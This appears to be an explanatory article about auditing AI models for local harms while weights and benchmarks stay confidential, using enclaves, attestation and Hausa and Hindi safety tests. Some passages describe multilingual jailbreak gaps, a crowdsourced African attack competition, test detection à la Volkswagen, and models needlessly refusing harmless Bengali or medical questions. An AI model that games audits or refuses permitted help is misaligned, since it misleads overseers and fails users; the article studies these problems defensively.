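# Trust-minimised AI auditing: testing models for local harms while weights and benchmarks stay confidential

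## What is trust-minimised AI auditing for?

Trust-minimised AI auditing is a group of methods for testing a company's AI model when the company will not share the model and the outside auditor will not share the test. Using secure hardware, cryptography and agreed procedures, the two parties can run the test together and keep their secrets, even if they have little reason to trust each other, and produce a result that an outsider has reason to believe.

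A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, consists mostly of its weights, a very large file of numbers. The company that builds the model, its developer, produces these numbers through training, and anyone with a copy can run the model or pass it on. Customers of a commercial chatbot never receive the weights. They send a prompt, which is a question or instruction in ordinary language, to computers that the developer controls, and get an answer back. Software can do the same in bulk through the developer's application programming interface (API). Engineers call this black-box access because the tester sees only the answers. White-box access also includes the model's internal workings, such as the weights and the calculations that lead to an answer.

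An evaluation is one test of a model, usually a set of prompts with rules for scoring the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, so that testers can run it on many models. An audit is broader than either, because it is an independent check of a model, or of a developer's claims about it, against a stated criterion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures something, from verification, which determines whether a particular claim is true. An audit can need both. For example, an auditor might measure that a model answered 97% of questions safely, and then have to verify the claim that the same model is the one now on sale.

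Brundage and colleagues also observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Privileged access has limits too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes inconsistent access, information that evaluators often cannot verify, and evaluation periods of days rather than weeks.

In an invented example, a health charity has written 600 unpublished prompts in Hausa, a language that tens of millions of people speak, mostly in Nigeria and Niger. The prompts are about medicines, such as how much fever syrup to give a small child or whether two kinds of tablet are safe together. The charity's pharmacists have written rules for what would make each answer dangerous, and a judge, either a person or a second AI model, will apply them. The charity wants to know how often a commercial chatbot gives dangerous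 advice, and it wants a health ministry to believe the result. The prompts are most useful while the developer has not seen them. If they leak into the model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may learn to answer those 600 questions safely but remain as dangerous as before on every other question about medicines.

### How outsiders test a closed model

Some developers publish their models' weights. The charity could download one of these models and run it on its own machine without showing anyone its prompts. It could not do this with a model whose weights are closed.

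The simplest option is then to send the 600 prompts through the API. The developer risks very little because the weights stay where they are. But the charity risks exposing its whole test, since the prompts reach the developer in plain text, as *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Google and several partner organisations, points out. The charity also has to trust the developer about which model answered. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) warns that a developer could swap versions of the model between the test and the public release, and so get a score that does not apply to the product people use.

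A contract can narrow the first of these risks. Under "zero data retention", a developer promises not to keep prompts and answers once it has processed them. Customers have to ask for this. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may contain prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and a customer needs its approval to opt out. Anthropic also decides who gets zero retention, and reserves the right to store material where the law requires it or to combat misuse. Separately, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) rules out training on enterprise customers' data unless they opt in, but the charity would be relying on that statement with no way to verify it.

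The terms also change. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will get through. After customers objected, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero retention while the company built a replacement. In November, Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reported the early release of that replacement. Under the new system, business customers still keep the records for 30 days, but in their own cloud storage and under their own encryption keys, and Anthropic's software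 periodically scans them for signs of attack.

This kind of monitoring may well mistake a safety benchmark for misuse, since six hundred prompts that test whether a model gives dangerous advice about medicines can look like attempts to get that advice. Under the June rules, if the automated system flags the prompts, a human reviewer could read them.

The charity cannot check that the developer keeps to the terms, whatever they are. Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether outside evaluators get zero retention, or whether anyone could verify it if they did. A promise about storage also covers only what happens after the model has answered. While the model is answering, the prompts are in readable form on the developer's side. According to Metz, OpenAI is testing a form of "private inference" that would hide them during that stage too. Some benchmark makers have protected themselves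 by withholding material. The team behind ARC-AGI, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model on a "semi-private" set of questions and did not expose its fully private set to the API.

If the developer gives the charity a copy of the weights, the charity can test in private, but the risk passes to the developer, whose most valuable asset is now on somebody else's computer. The developer has a contract but no technical means of enforcing it, as Help Net Security notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026), which describes one attempt at a remedy. Few developers accept this. Trask and colleagues say that some evaluators, mostly people with close ties to the developer, get direct access to weights for specialised work. But they know of no outside evaluator who has received a readable copy of a leading model's weights to protect a benchmark,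 so a small health charity is unlikely to get one.

A third party could hold both the model and the benchmark. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a service, the AI Technology Evaluation, in July 2026. Data providers submit unpublished datasets, model providers submit models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment and publishes the scores. NIST (2026) calls itself a "neutral 3rd party". The programme started with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and video events. NIST promises to protect what it receives as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

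Both sides have to trust the intermediary, and one breach could expose the weights and the benchmark together. The developer also has to give up some control over the process, which Bucknall and colleagues expect to be politically difficult. The two sides must also agree on who counts as neutral, and a developer in China or a charity in Nigeria may not consider a US agency neutral.

OpenMined, the non-profit that writes the PySyft software, claims in its announcement *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that every earlier evaluation forced one side to take on the risk. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), writing from the developer's side in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the same choice: either the evaluator hands over its prompts or the developer hands over its weights. OpenMined's claim is too broad, because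 open weights and intermediaries are exceptions, but it fits the usual case of a closed model and no third party.

### The mutual privacy problem

Bucknall and colleagues call this bind the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let $M$ be the model owner and $E$ the evaluator, and let $I_M$ and $I_E$ be the information that each of them has. "Information" is meant generously: it includes access to things such as weights and datasets, and also assurances, for example that a fact one side has supplied is accurate. Each party has a private set, $P_M \subset I_M$ or $P_E \subset I_E$, which it wants to keep from the other. Each also has a required set, made up of things the other party has and it needs for the evaluation, so that $R_E \subset I_M$ and $R_M \subset I_E$. A mutual privacy problem exists when

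$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset.$$

The evaluator and the owner each need something that the other wants to hide. If only one of them does, the privacy problem is one-sided.

The paper misdescribes the condition $P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset$ as the case in which the model owner wants to know something that the evaluator would like to keep private. The formula means the reverse, that the evaluator requires something from the owner's private set. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, because the mutual problem needs both overlaps.

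Bucknall and colleagues fill the sets roughly as follows, with the caution that no single evaluation need involve every item:

- The developer wants to hide the weights, the model's architecture, the training methods and training data, the procedure for generating answers, sometimes the exact version, and the details of its safeguards.
- The evaluator needs to know which version it is testing and whether the public gets the same one. For some tests it also needs a version without safeguards, the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, the model's internals, or enough sight of the training data to tell whether the test questions were in it.
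- The evaluator wants to hide its prompts, and often its methods and scoring measures as well.
- The developer needs assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits and is handling confidential material securely.

The case for hiding methods as well as prompts rests partly on the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the company's cars recognised the official test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the run, and the emission controls worked properly only then. Bucknall and colleagues think a carmaker with less detailed knowledge of the test could not have done this so precisely. They add that an AI developer would not need to detect tests this way, since it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the model throughout.

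Bucknall and colleagues concede that the developer may have no explicit need to read the prompts. It needs to know that the charity is not, for instance, trying to extract the model, and the ordinary way to find out is to watch what the charity does. Similarly, the charity doesn't need the weights themselves. It needs the answers they produce, and evidence that they are the weights of the product on sale. Confidentiality is difficult because the weights and prompts have to be on the same computer for the test, and whoever controls that computer can ordinarily read both. One possible solution is a computer that neither side can look into. Another is to provide assurances that each side can check without seeing the other's secret.

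One argument against hiding the test is that outsiders cannot judge a benchmark they cannot read. Another is that a developer who knows the method can help improve it. Anthropic's staff made the second point after an early audit by ARC, the group now known as METR. After reading the final report, they thought they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known more about the approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that evaluators could get much of that help through deeper access to the model, and that an accrediting body could vouch for evaluators whose tests stay private. That seems right, but the public would then have to trust the accrediting body too.

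### Three guarantees, and whom each rests on

A trust-minimised design reduces the number of parties that need to be honest and specifies which ones still do, so it is not "trustless". The leading approach uses an enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. Trask and colleagues, who built their system on enclaves, say that cheating is still possible but would require the company that runs the computer to collude with the company that made the chip. They add that both sides of the audit must have good reason to trust the software inside the enclave. Whether this is enough for the charity depends on who the two companies are, and on whether one of them is also the developer.

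The parties want three guarantees: the weights stay secret, the benchmark stays secret, and the result has integrity, meaning that the score came from the named model on the agreed prompts and nobody altered it on the way. Trask and colleagues discuss secrecy under "privacy" and the honest running of the test under "veracity". An arrangement can do well on one guarantee and badly on another, as the table shows for the Hausa case.

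| Arrangement | For the weights to stay secret, the developer relies on | For the prompts to stay secret, the charity relies on | For the score to be sound, the ministry relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing through the API | its own security | the developer | the developer for the right model, the charity for honest scoring |
| Handing over the weights | the charity | its own security | the charity for the test, the developer for sending the weights it really uses |
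| Trusted intermediary | the intermediary | the intermediary | the intermediary for the test, the developer for submitting the right model |
| Enclave | the chip maker, the computer's operator and the software | the chip maker, the computer's operator and the software | the same parties, and some check that the tested model is the one on sale |

The guarantees can conflict, so that improving integrity weakens secrecy. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed an enclave-based audit whose users must trust the hardware vendor, and considered running the same audit separately on several vendors' hardware. A sceptical ministry could then rely on the result from the vendor it trusts, but the weights and prompts would sit in several enclaves, and breaking any one of them would be enough to leak both.

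## Why test for local harms with local benchmarks?

The health charity could avoid most of this trouble if a general safety test, translated into Hausa, found the same faults as its own 600 prompts. A developer or a government institute could then run the translated test, and nobody would need a secret benchmark from a small organisation. The case for local benchmarks therefore depends on whether models cause harms that general tests miss, and whether people who know a place are better at finding them.

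### What makes a harm local

A local harm, such as hate speech, depends on a place's language, law, culture or institutions. *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024), by Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian group that builds datasets and tools against online abuse, mentions caste-based insults such as *chapri*. It also describes a false rumour that B. R. Ambedkar, who headed the committee that drafted India's constitution, had sexually assaulted a woman. Ambedkar was a leader of the Dalits, the communities at the bottom of the caste order, and people spread the rumour to disparage Dalits. A tester in California would probably not think to check whether a chatbot will help write a post repeating the rumour.

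Local law can turn an ordinary question into a harmful one. In India it is illegal to reveal the sex of a foetus or to identify the victim of a sex crime. For this reason, Tattle's experts objected to the safety standard Tattle was working from, which treated factual answers about crimes as safe.

Medical questions can be just as local. For *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025) collected health questions from Indian users. One person has dengue and has heard that papaya leaves help. Another asks whether someone with low blood pressure can fast for the festival of Shivratri, and a third asks which days a government scheme offers check-ups to pregnant women.

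A correct answer can also fail the person who asked. In a scenario from *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a woman writes in a mix of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want him jailed and asks how she can stay safe. The chatbot replies in English with the section of the law under which she can complain. CIP thinks this would pass most benchmarks, though a counsellor would have given her the number of a confidential helpline and explained that a protection order would not send her husband to prison. Tattle's experts noticed a similar failure, in which a model answered prompts about self-harm or domestic violence with contacts in other countries.

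Detecting election falsehoods also requires local knowledge. A tester has to know the current rules in a place to recognise that a chatbot has given the wrong registration deadline there, or recommended an identity card that polling staff will refuse.

### Safeguards that weaken outside English

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, mostly with examples in English, and the refusals carry over imperfectly to other languages. Government bodies from eight countries and the European Union measured this in a joint test led by Singapore, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). They translated about 700 English prompts into nine languages, though not every prompt into every language. Speakers of each language then judged the answers of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.

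One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%, though the report does not identify which was which. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. But on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in some categories, so a good score for one is weak evidence about the other. Both models protected privacy better in some other languages than in English.

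Vij and colleagues did a single run per language and call their results indicative. Both models date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to the commercial chatbots of late 2026. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also mentions an earlier red-teaming challenge, in which people across Asia-Pacific tried to make models misbehave, but gives no failure rates for it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, still treats the problem as current. Its 2026 brief on weapons and cyber-attacks, *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, accepts that safety training can work less well outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages. The brief cites the joint test as an example, so it is not wholly independent confirmation.

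*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 of them on safety, and reports larger gaps. The safety filter WildGuard scored 79 out of 100 at spotting harmful text in Singlish, the Singaporean creole that draws on English, Malay, Hokkien and Tamil. It scored 2 in Tamil, which people in Singapore also use. In another of the studies reviewed, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers substantially more often in colloquial Indonesian and in Javanese.

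Safeguards can also be too strict. One type of filter, which blocks text that looks statistically unfamiliar, stopped 87% of harmless questions in Bengali. A Hausa chatbot that refused every question about medicines would score perfectly on a test of dangerous advice but would not help a parent with a feverish child. Mustafa and Wu found only five benchmarks that systematically measured needless refusals.

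These weaknesses are a good reason to test in Hausa, but they don't yet show that Hausa speakers have to write the test, because translated English prompts were enough to reveal many of them.

### What translation leaves out

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry-backed non-profit MLCommons, is a useful case because its makers tried both approaches. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe version 1.0, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, and advice on health, law, money and elections. It has 24,000 English prompts in two equal sets, drawn at random from the same pool:

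- Developers can use the practice set to find and fix problems. MLCommons publishes a tenth of it, so that outsiders can see what kind of questions it contains, and supplies the rest on request.
- MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and grades models on it. It also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate in, to check whether a model has merely learned the test.

A model earns the top grade if no more than 0.1% of its answers break the rules, which is 12 answers in 12,000. The other grades depend on how it compares with the best small open models. Developers may not tune a model to refuse the tested topics selectively. If they advertise a system's grade, that system must have the same weights and safety features as the one MLCommons tested. Breaking these rules for developers can lead to a permanent ban.

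The secrecy is incomplete. MLCommons accessed some of the systems through APIs, so those developers' computers received its prompts, just as they would receive the charity's.

For local harms, though, the content is the bigger problem. Ghosh and colleagues say the standard is "in no way regionalized", and that its writers worked in American English and followed US cultural norms. On questions about health, law, money and elections, graders check whether the answer gives advice and whether it includes a disclaimer, but not whether it is true. A chatbot could therefore pass after telling a mother to give her child a dangerous dose of fever syrup, as long as it also told her to consult a doctor.

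MLCommons allowed its main suppliers to combine machine translation with human revision for a planned Hindi version. It knew this approach had limits, and chose Tattle to write Hindi prompts differently. Tattle brought together 24 Hindi speakers, including journalists, social workers, psychologists and researchers, for six online workshops in September and October 2024. It looked for people who belonged to or worked with communities that often face hatred, or who understood how perpetrators think.

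The project produced about 2,000 prompts, half on hate and half on sex-related crimes. The experts wrote 852 of them in full. Tattle's staff made most of the others from stereotypes and templates, and used a language model for about 100. Religion was the most common target in the hate prompts, with 228, and caste accounted for 131.

Tattle also read a sample of Hindi prompts from another supplier and concluded that the hate prompts were translations from American English. Several were about prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hatred in India, and the Hindi was far too formal. The supplier's prompts on sex crimes were more relevant but left out a range of Indian practices and settings.

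Tattle was comparing a rival's work with its own, and its experts did not review each other's prompts. The comparison is still decent evidence that local writers ask different questions, but it cannot show that models fail those questions more often, because Tattle's task was to write prompts, not to score models.

Most multilingual testing still relies on translation. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 benchmarks in 219 languages and found that 56% of "dataset-language instances" were translations from English. An instance is one dataset in one language, so a dataset translated into fifty languages counts fifty times, and the share of benchmarks that are translations can differ from 56%. Mustafa and Wu counted whole benchmarks and found that only two of 37 were entirely translated, while 25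 mixed native, translated or machine-written material.

Safety tests are scarcest in the languages with the least digital text, where they make up about 1% of the instances Uppadhyay and colleagues counted, compared with 7% in the ten best-resourced languages. Translated tests can also inherit contamination. If a model has seen the English original in training, its score on the translation may be inflated, and the usual checks for matching text will not detect this.

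There is some evidence that locally written benchmarks give better measurements than translated ones. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) compares benchmark results with the judgements of local people. The correlation was 0.68 for localised benchmarks and 0.47 for translated ones, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. These figures are not specific to safety, so they are only indirect evidence about harm.

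A more direct example from Mustafa and Wu's review is FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that includes local values such as harmony. Its prompts drew unsafe answers from ChatGPT 53% of the time, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other Chinese benchmarks. But the FLAMES prompts were also trickier, so we can't tell from these numbers how much of the difference came from cultural knowledge.

The people who judge the answers need local knowledge too. In the joint test, Canadian staff translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law and the norms of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use became invalid.

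### Tests built in Africa and India

The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark came out of a competition that invited people to make models misbehave in African languages. The GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, and Zindi, a platform for data scientists, launched it in March 2026. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks. The organisers removed invalid entries and near-duplicates, and several AI judges scored the rest on a 20-point scale that included cultural specificity. Attacks also had to work again under controlled conditions. In the end, 4,216 attacks remained, about one in ten of those submitted.

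A third of these prompts are in Swahili and 22% are in Hausa, with smaller shares in Yoruba, Igbo, Zulu, Afrikaans, Amharic and Akan. Across all languages, 7.7% of the prompts are about unsafe medical advice. If that share is the same in every language, the benchmark has about 70 medical prompts in Hausa, so it would not replace the charity's 600.

The organisers published no scores or failure rates for any model, as reported in tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages*. Such rates would be hard to interpret anyway. The organisers kept only attacks that had worked, so the models in the competition would do much worse on this set than on the questions people normally ask. The benchmark is also public, so developers can train on it.

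Samiksha, a project in India, tests AI models with everyday questions instead of attacks. CIP ran it with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that pays people in low-income communities for data work. In the health pilot that Hamna and colleagues describe, researchers first asked five civil society groups what people want to know and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions based on their own concerns. They also adapted questions from the groups' chatbot logs.

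Native speakers rated three models' answers for clarity, helpfulness, completeness and accuracy. They had no reference answers from doctors, and "accuracy" meant whether the information seemed right to an ordinary reader. Such ratings are a sensible way to find out whether people can use an answer, but an ordinary reader may not notice a plausible wrong dose, so the Hausa charity would still need its pharmacists.

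The full project is much larger. CIP reported more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six subject areas, with over 100,000 manual evaluations. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, gives different totals: over 23,000 questions in four areas, and 150,000 human assessments covering 17 models. The team consulted 14 civil society groups and added expert reviews. Performance varied systematically by language and subject, and automatic judges often disagreed with people. The project is good evidence that local testing is possible on a large scale, although it mostly compares the quality of answers and does not count dangerous ones.

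### Could developers write these tests themselves?

Developers have far more money than a health charity and could hire the same pharmacists. Some are already building local tests. According to IBM's *Can your AI reason across the Indic language spectrum?*, OpenAI made IndQA, which covers 12 languages and 10 subjects, including law and health. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of 2026 include a commitment on multilingual and contextual evaluation.

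MLCommons has collected more than 7,000 prompts that pair text with images for a newer project, in which Google and Microsoft are partners. Regional partners in four places developed the prompts and decide what counts as a good answer. In an example from Singapore, a user asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. A good answer warns that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like a phrase about a funeral.

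So developers can get local knowledge if they pay for it or work with people who have it. But IndQA tests whether a model understands Indian culture, not whether it does harm in India. Developers also choose what to publish. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, mostly from third parties. The developers' reporting on social effects was sparse and often superficial, and their reporting on bias was declining. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

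Reuel and colleagues measured what developers report. Developers may well run other tests that they never publish, but a health ministry cannot act on results it has not seen. A developer that writes its own test also knows all the questions, so a good score is as hard to interpret as one on a leaked benchmark.

Local organisations are usually more independent but have less time. The five health groups in the Samiksha pilot were keen to help without pay but could manage only a few hours each. Tattle's experts found the workshops emotionally taxing, and some accepted its offer of psychological support. A locally written test may still not be representative. About two-thirds of the contributors to AraSafe, an Arabic benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, came from Egypt.

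Benchmark makers can share some of the burden. *Inspect India Evals* (2026), an open-source set of six Indian benchmarks, runs on software from the UK's AI Safety Institute, so its makers did not have to build all the testing machinery. The charity could also borrow AILuminate's two-set design, perhaps giving the developer 100 of its 600 prompts to practise on and keeping the other 500 for the audit. The developer could then fix real faults in Hausa, and the hidden prompts would show whether the model had also improved on questions the developer had never seen.

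## How can weights and test questions both stay hidden?

Even the 500 prompts that the charity keeps back have to be loaded onto the same computer as the weights. If the charity and the developer rent that computer, the cloud company can ordinarily read everything in its memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among several customers. An enclave prevents this, but it does not protect the charity and the developer from each other, so the audit needs further rules.

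### Keys, encrypted memory and attestation

Early enclaves, such as Intel's SGX, protected a single program and had little memory. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift that began around 2019 towards confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole operating system and everything running on it. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. A language model and its supporting software fit much more easily into a confidential virtual machine than into an early enclave.

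The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a different key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything written to disk. According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company that physically inspected the memory or the disk would find only encrypted data.

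An enclave doesn't keep data confidential if the software inside it sends the data out. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that runs in an enclave but passes each prompt to Anthropic's Claude through the API. The enclave works as designed, but Anthropic still receives the prompts. So the charity needs to know exactly what software is running, which attestation is meant to show.

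As each layer of software loads, the system computes its hash, a short code that changes if anything in the software changes. The first layer is the firmware, which starts the machine. Then come the core of the operating system and the programs that run on it. Each layer measures the next one before handing over control, and the chip combines the results into a running value. In simplified form,

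$$m_i = H(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i)),$$

where $L_i$ is the $i$-th layer, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means joining two values end to end. A change to any layer changes the final value, $\mu$. The chip then signs a report, which Thijsman and colleagues write as

$$\rho = \text{Attest}(\mu, H(pk), n).$$

Here $n$ is a random number the charity has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The public key $pk$ is one the enclave has just created, and the charity can use it to encrypt its prompts. Only the enclave can decrypt them, because the matching private key stays inside it.

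The value $\mu$ on its own only shows that some particular software is running. To learn what that software does, someone has to read its source code and confirm that it produces the same hash. Reproducible builds make this possible because anyone who compiles the source gets a bit-for-bit identical file. The charity could ask a university to compile it. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

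Full reproducibility is still unusual, as Gloria Z notes, and many projects rely on a trusted build service instead. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) explores another option: compiling the software inside an enclave, so that even an untrusted system can produce a program whose origin others can verify. The lowest layers of a processor's software are closed, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues are partly reassured because every customer gets the same version of these layers, which makes it hard for a cloud operator to use them against one victim.

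Attestation can also cover too little. Thijsman and colleagues say that the most basic form mainly covers hardware and firmware, and that cloud customers may get little or no evidence about the programs that handle their data. A setting that turns on logging could also expose the charity's prompts, even if every program in the enclave has the right hash. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's enclave design.

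Before sending anything, each party checks that the manufacturer's certificates are valid, that the report contains its own random number, and that the hashes match the software it has agreed to. It should also refuse chips whose firmware has known flaws. The charity and the developer do this separately, so neither has to accept the other's verdict.

### Protecting two users from each other

Enclaves were designed for a simpler problem, in which one customer distrusts the cloud company. The customer chooses everything inside the enclave and only has to keep the operator out. Thijsman and colleagues observe that ordinary confidential virtual machines are designed on the assumption that everyone inside trusts each other. In an audit, the developer's program for running the model would be in the same machine as the charity's prompts and could copy them, and the charity's scoring program could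 copy the weights.

If both sides can read all the code, the solution is fairly simple. Trask and colleagues illustrate it with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. The millionaires agree on a short public program that takes two numbers, announces which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Each checks that the enclave is running that program before sending a number.

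In an AI audit, though, the code may also be secret, because the developer's program can reveal how the model is built and the charity's can reveal how it scores answers. But neither side should approve a program it cannot read.

Trask and colleagues' answer relies on even a secret program being made of basic operations that are not secret. A language model mostly multiplies and adds large arrays of numbers, using functions from public software libraries such as PyTorch. The two sides can agree on an allow-list of functions that do arithmetic and cannot send or store data anywhere it might leak. The developer redacts the confidential parts of its program, and a tool called syft-restrict checks that those parts use only functions on the list. The charity can hide parts of its scoring program in the same way, if its allow-list also protects the weights.

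This compromise is sensible, but it fails if someone puts a harmful function on the list by mistake. It also requires the developer to run its model using only functions that the other side can inspect. Google found this too difficult in its pilot with a Gemini model, so the evaluator had to accept some code that nobody outside Google had checked.

Thijsman and colleagues instead keep each party's code in its own sandbox inside the enclave. The parties first agree on a manifest, a document that lists who is taking part, which program may read which data, and who receives each output. The enclave locks the manifest and includes it in the attestation, so everyone can check that they have agreed to the same rules before sending anything. Changing the rules afterwards requires a full reset. The prototype ran on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, the chips that normally run large AI models,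 and did not check participants' identities, so it is some way from being usable for a commercial audit.

Even a strict manifest controls only which outputs may leave. The system does not inspect what they contain, so a dishonest program could hide a secret in a permitted result. The best defence is to keep the result small. A whole number from 0 to 500 carries at most $\log_2 501 \approx 9$ bits of information, roughly one letter of text, which leaves almost no room for stolen weights. If the charity's program also exports 500 written answers, it could hide far more in them, so the developer would want to confirm that it passes them on unaltered.

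### The Hausa audit, step by step

Trask and colleagues set out a procedure that uses OpenMined's PySyft software to manage the uploads and approvals. For the charity, it would go roughly like this:

1. The charity and the developer agree on which model to test, what the result will be and who will receive it. Here the result is the number of dangerous answers out of 500, and both sides get it.
2. One of them, say the developer, rents an enclave with a GPU from a cloud company. Paying for the enclave gives the developer the power to switch it off, but no other privilege.
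3. Each side asks the enclave for an attestation and checks it.
4. The developer uploads a mock model, which takes prompts and returns answers in the right format but contains nothing secret. The charity uses it to write and debug its scoring program. Its 100 practice prompts can serve as the mock benchmark. If the real model has a standard interface, the two sides can skip this step.
5. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. The developer sends the weights and the program that runs them, and the charity sends its 500 prompts, its pharmacists' rules and its scoring program. Both may black out parts of their code.
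6. Each side reads the other's code, with evidence that the hidden parts use only functions on the allow-list, and approves it or refuses.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the model on the prompts and scores the answers.
8. The enclave releases the agreed number and shuts down. Its memory key disappears, and with it any readable copy of the weights and prompts.

Step 7 works only if software can do the scoring. A second AI model could act as the judge inside the enclave, but it might miss a wrong dose in a Hausa answer. Alternatively, the enclave could encrypt the answers and send them to the charity's pharmacists to mark. The developer would lose little, since any customer can collect 500 answers. But the attestation covers only what happened inside the enclave, so the health ministry would have to trust the pharmacists' marking or have its own pharmacists check a sample.

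OpenMined tried an early version of this procedure in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. According to Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for the secret weights, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the secret test questions. The model and data entered the enclave only after both sides had approved the code, which is safer for a charity worried about leaks than uploading first. The researcher who wrote the test had to attach policies on inputs, outputs and running conditions, and both organisations could read a log of every action.

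The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computer needed only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the material, run the test and return the result. People spent the rest setting up and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call. Participants also found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser. A test of five questions is weak evidence of how a full audit would run, but it suggests that a charity without engineers would struggle more with the review than with the computing.

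### Attestable Audits

The procedure so far gives the two parties a result, but the ministry did not see the test run, and a parent using the chatbot does not know whether it is the model the charity tested. Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues, addresses both problems with a public log. The auditor first agrees on the test code and data with a regulator, so at least one outside body has seen the benchmark. Three steps follow.

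The first step is optional. If the model is too big for the enclave, the developer can compress it there by storing each weight with less precision. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the hash of the original model to the hash of the compressed version.

In the second stage, the audit, the developer and the auditor send their encrypted material to a fresh enclave. The test runs in a sandbox so that malicious code from either side cannot tamper with the result. It produces a single overall score. The enclave signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data, and the statement goes into the public log. Anyone can then see that a particular model got that score on a particular test, without seeing the model or the test.

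The third step happens when people use the model. The developer runs its public service in an enclave too, which starts only if the model's hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score. A parent who was given dangerous dosing advice could use the attestation to prove to a regulator that the advice came from an audited model.

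This addresses the risk that a developer tests one version and sells another, but it demands much more of the developer, which would have to serve its customers from enclaves every day instead of renting one for an afternoon. A hash also identifies a model only if the method for computing it is sound. Gloria Z warns that a careless method, such as one that does not fix the order of the weights, could give two quite different models the same hash.

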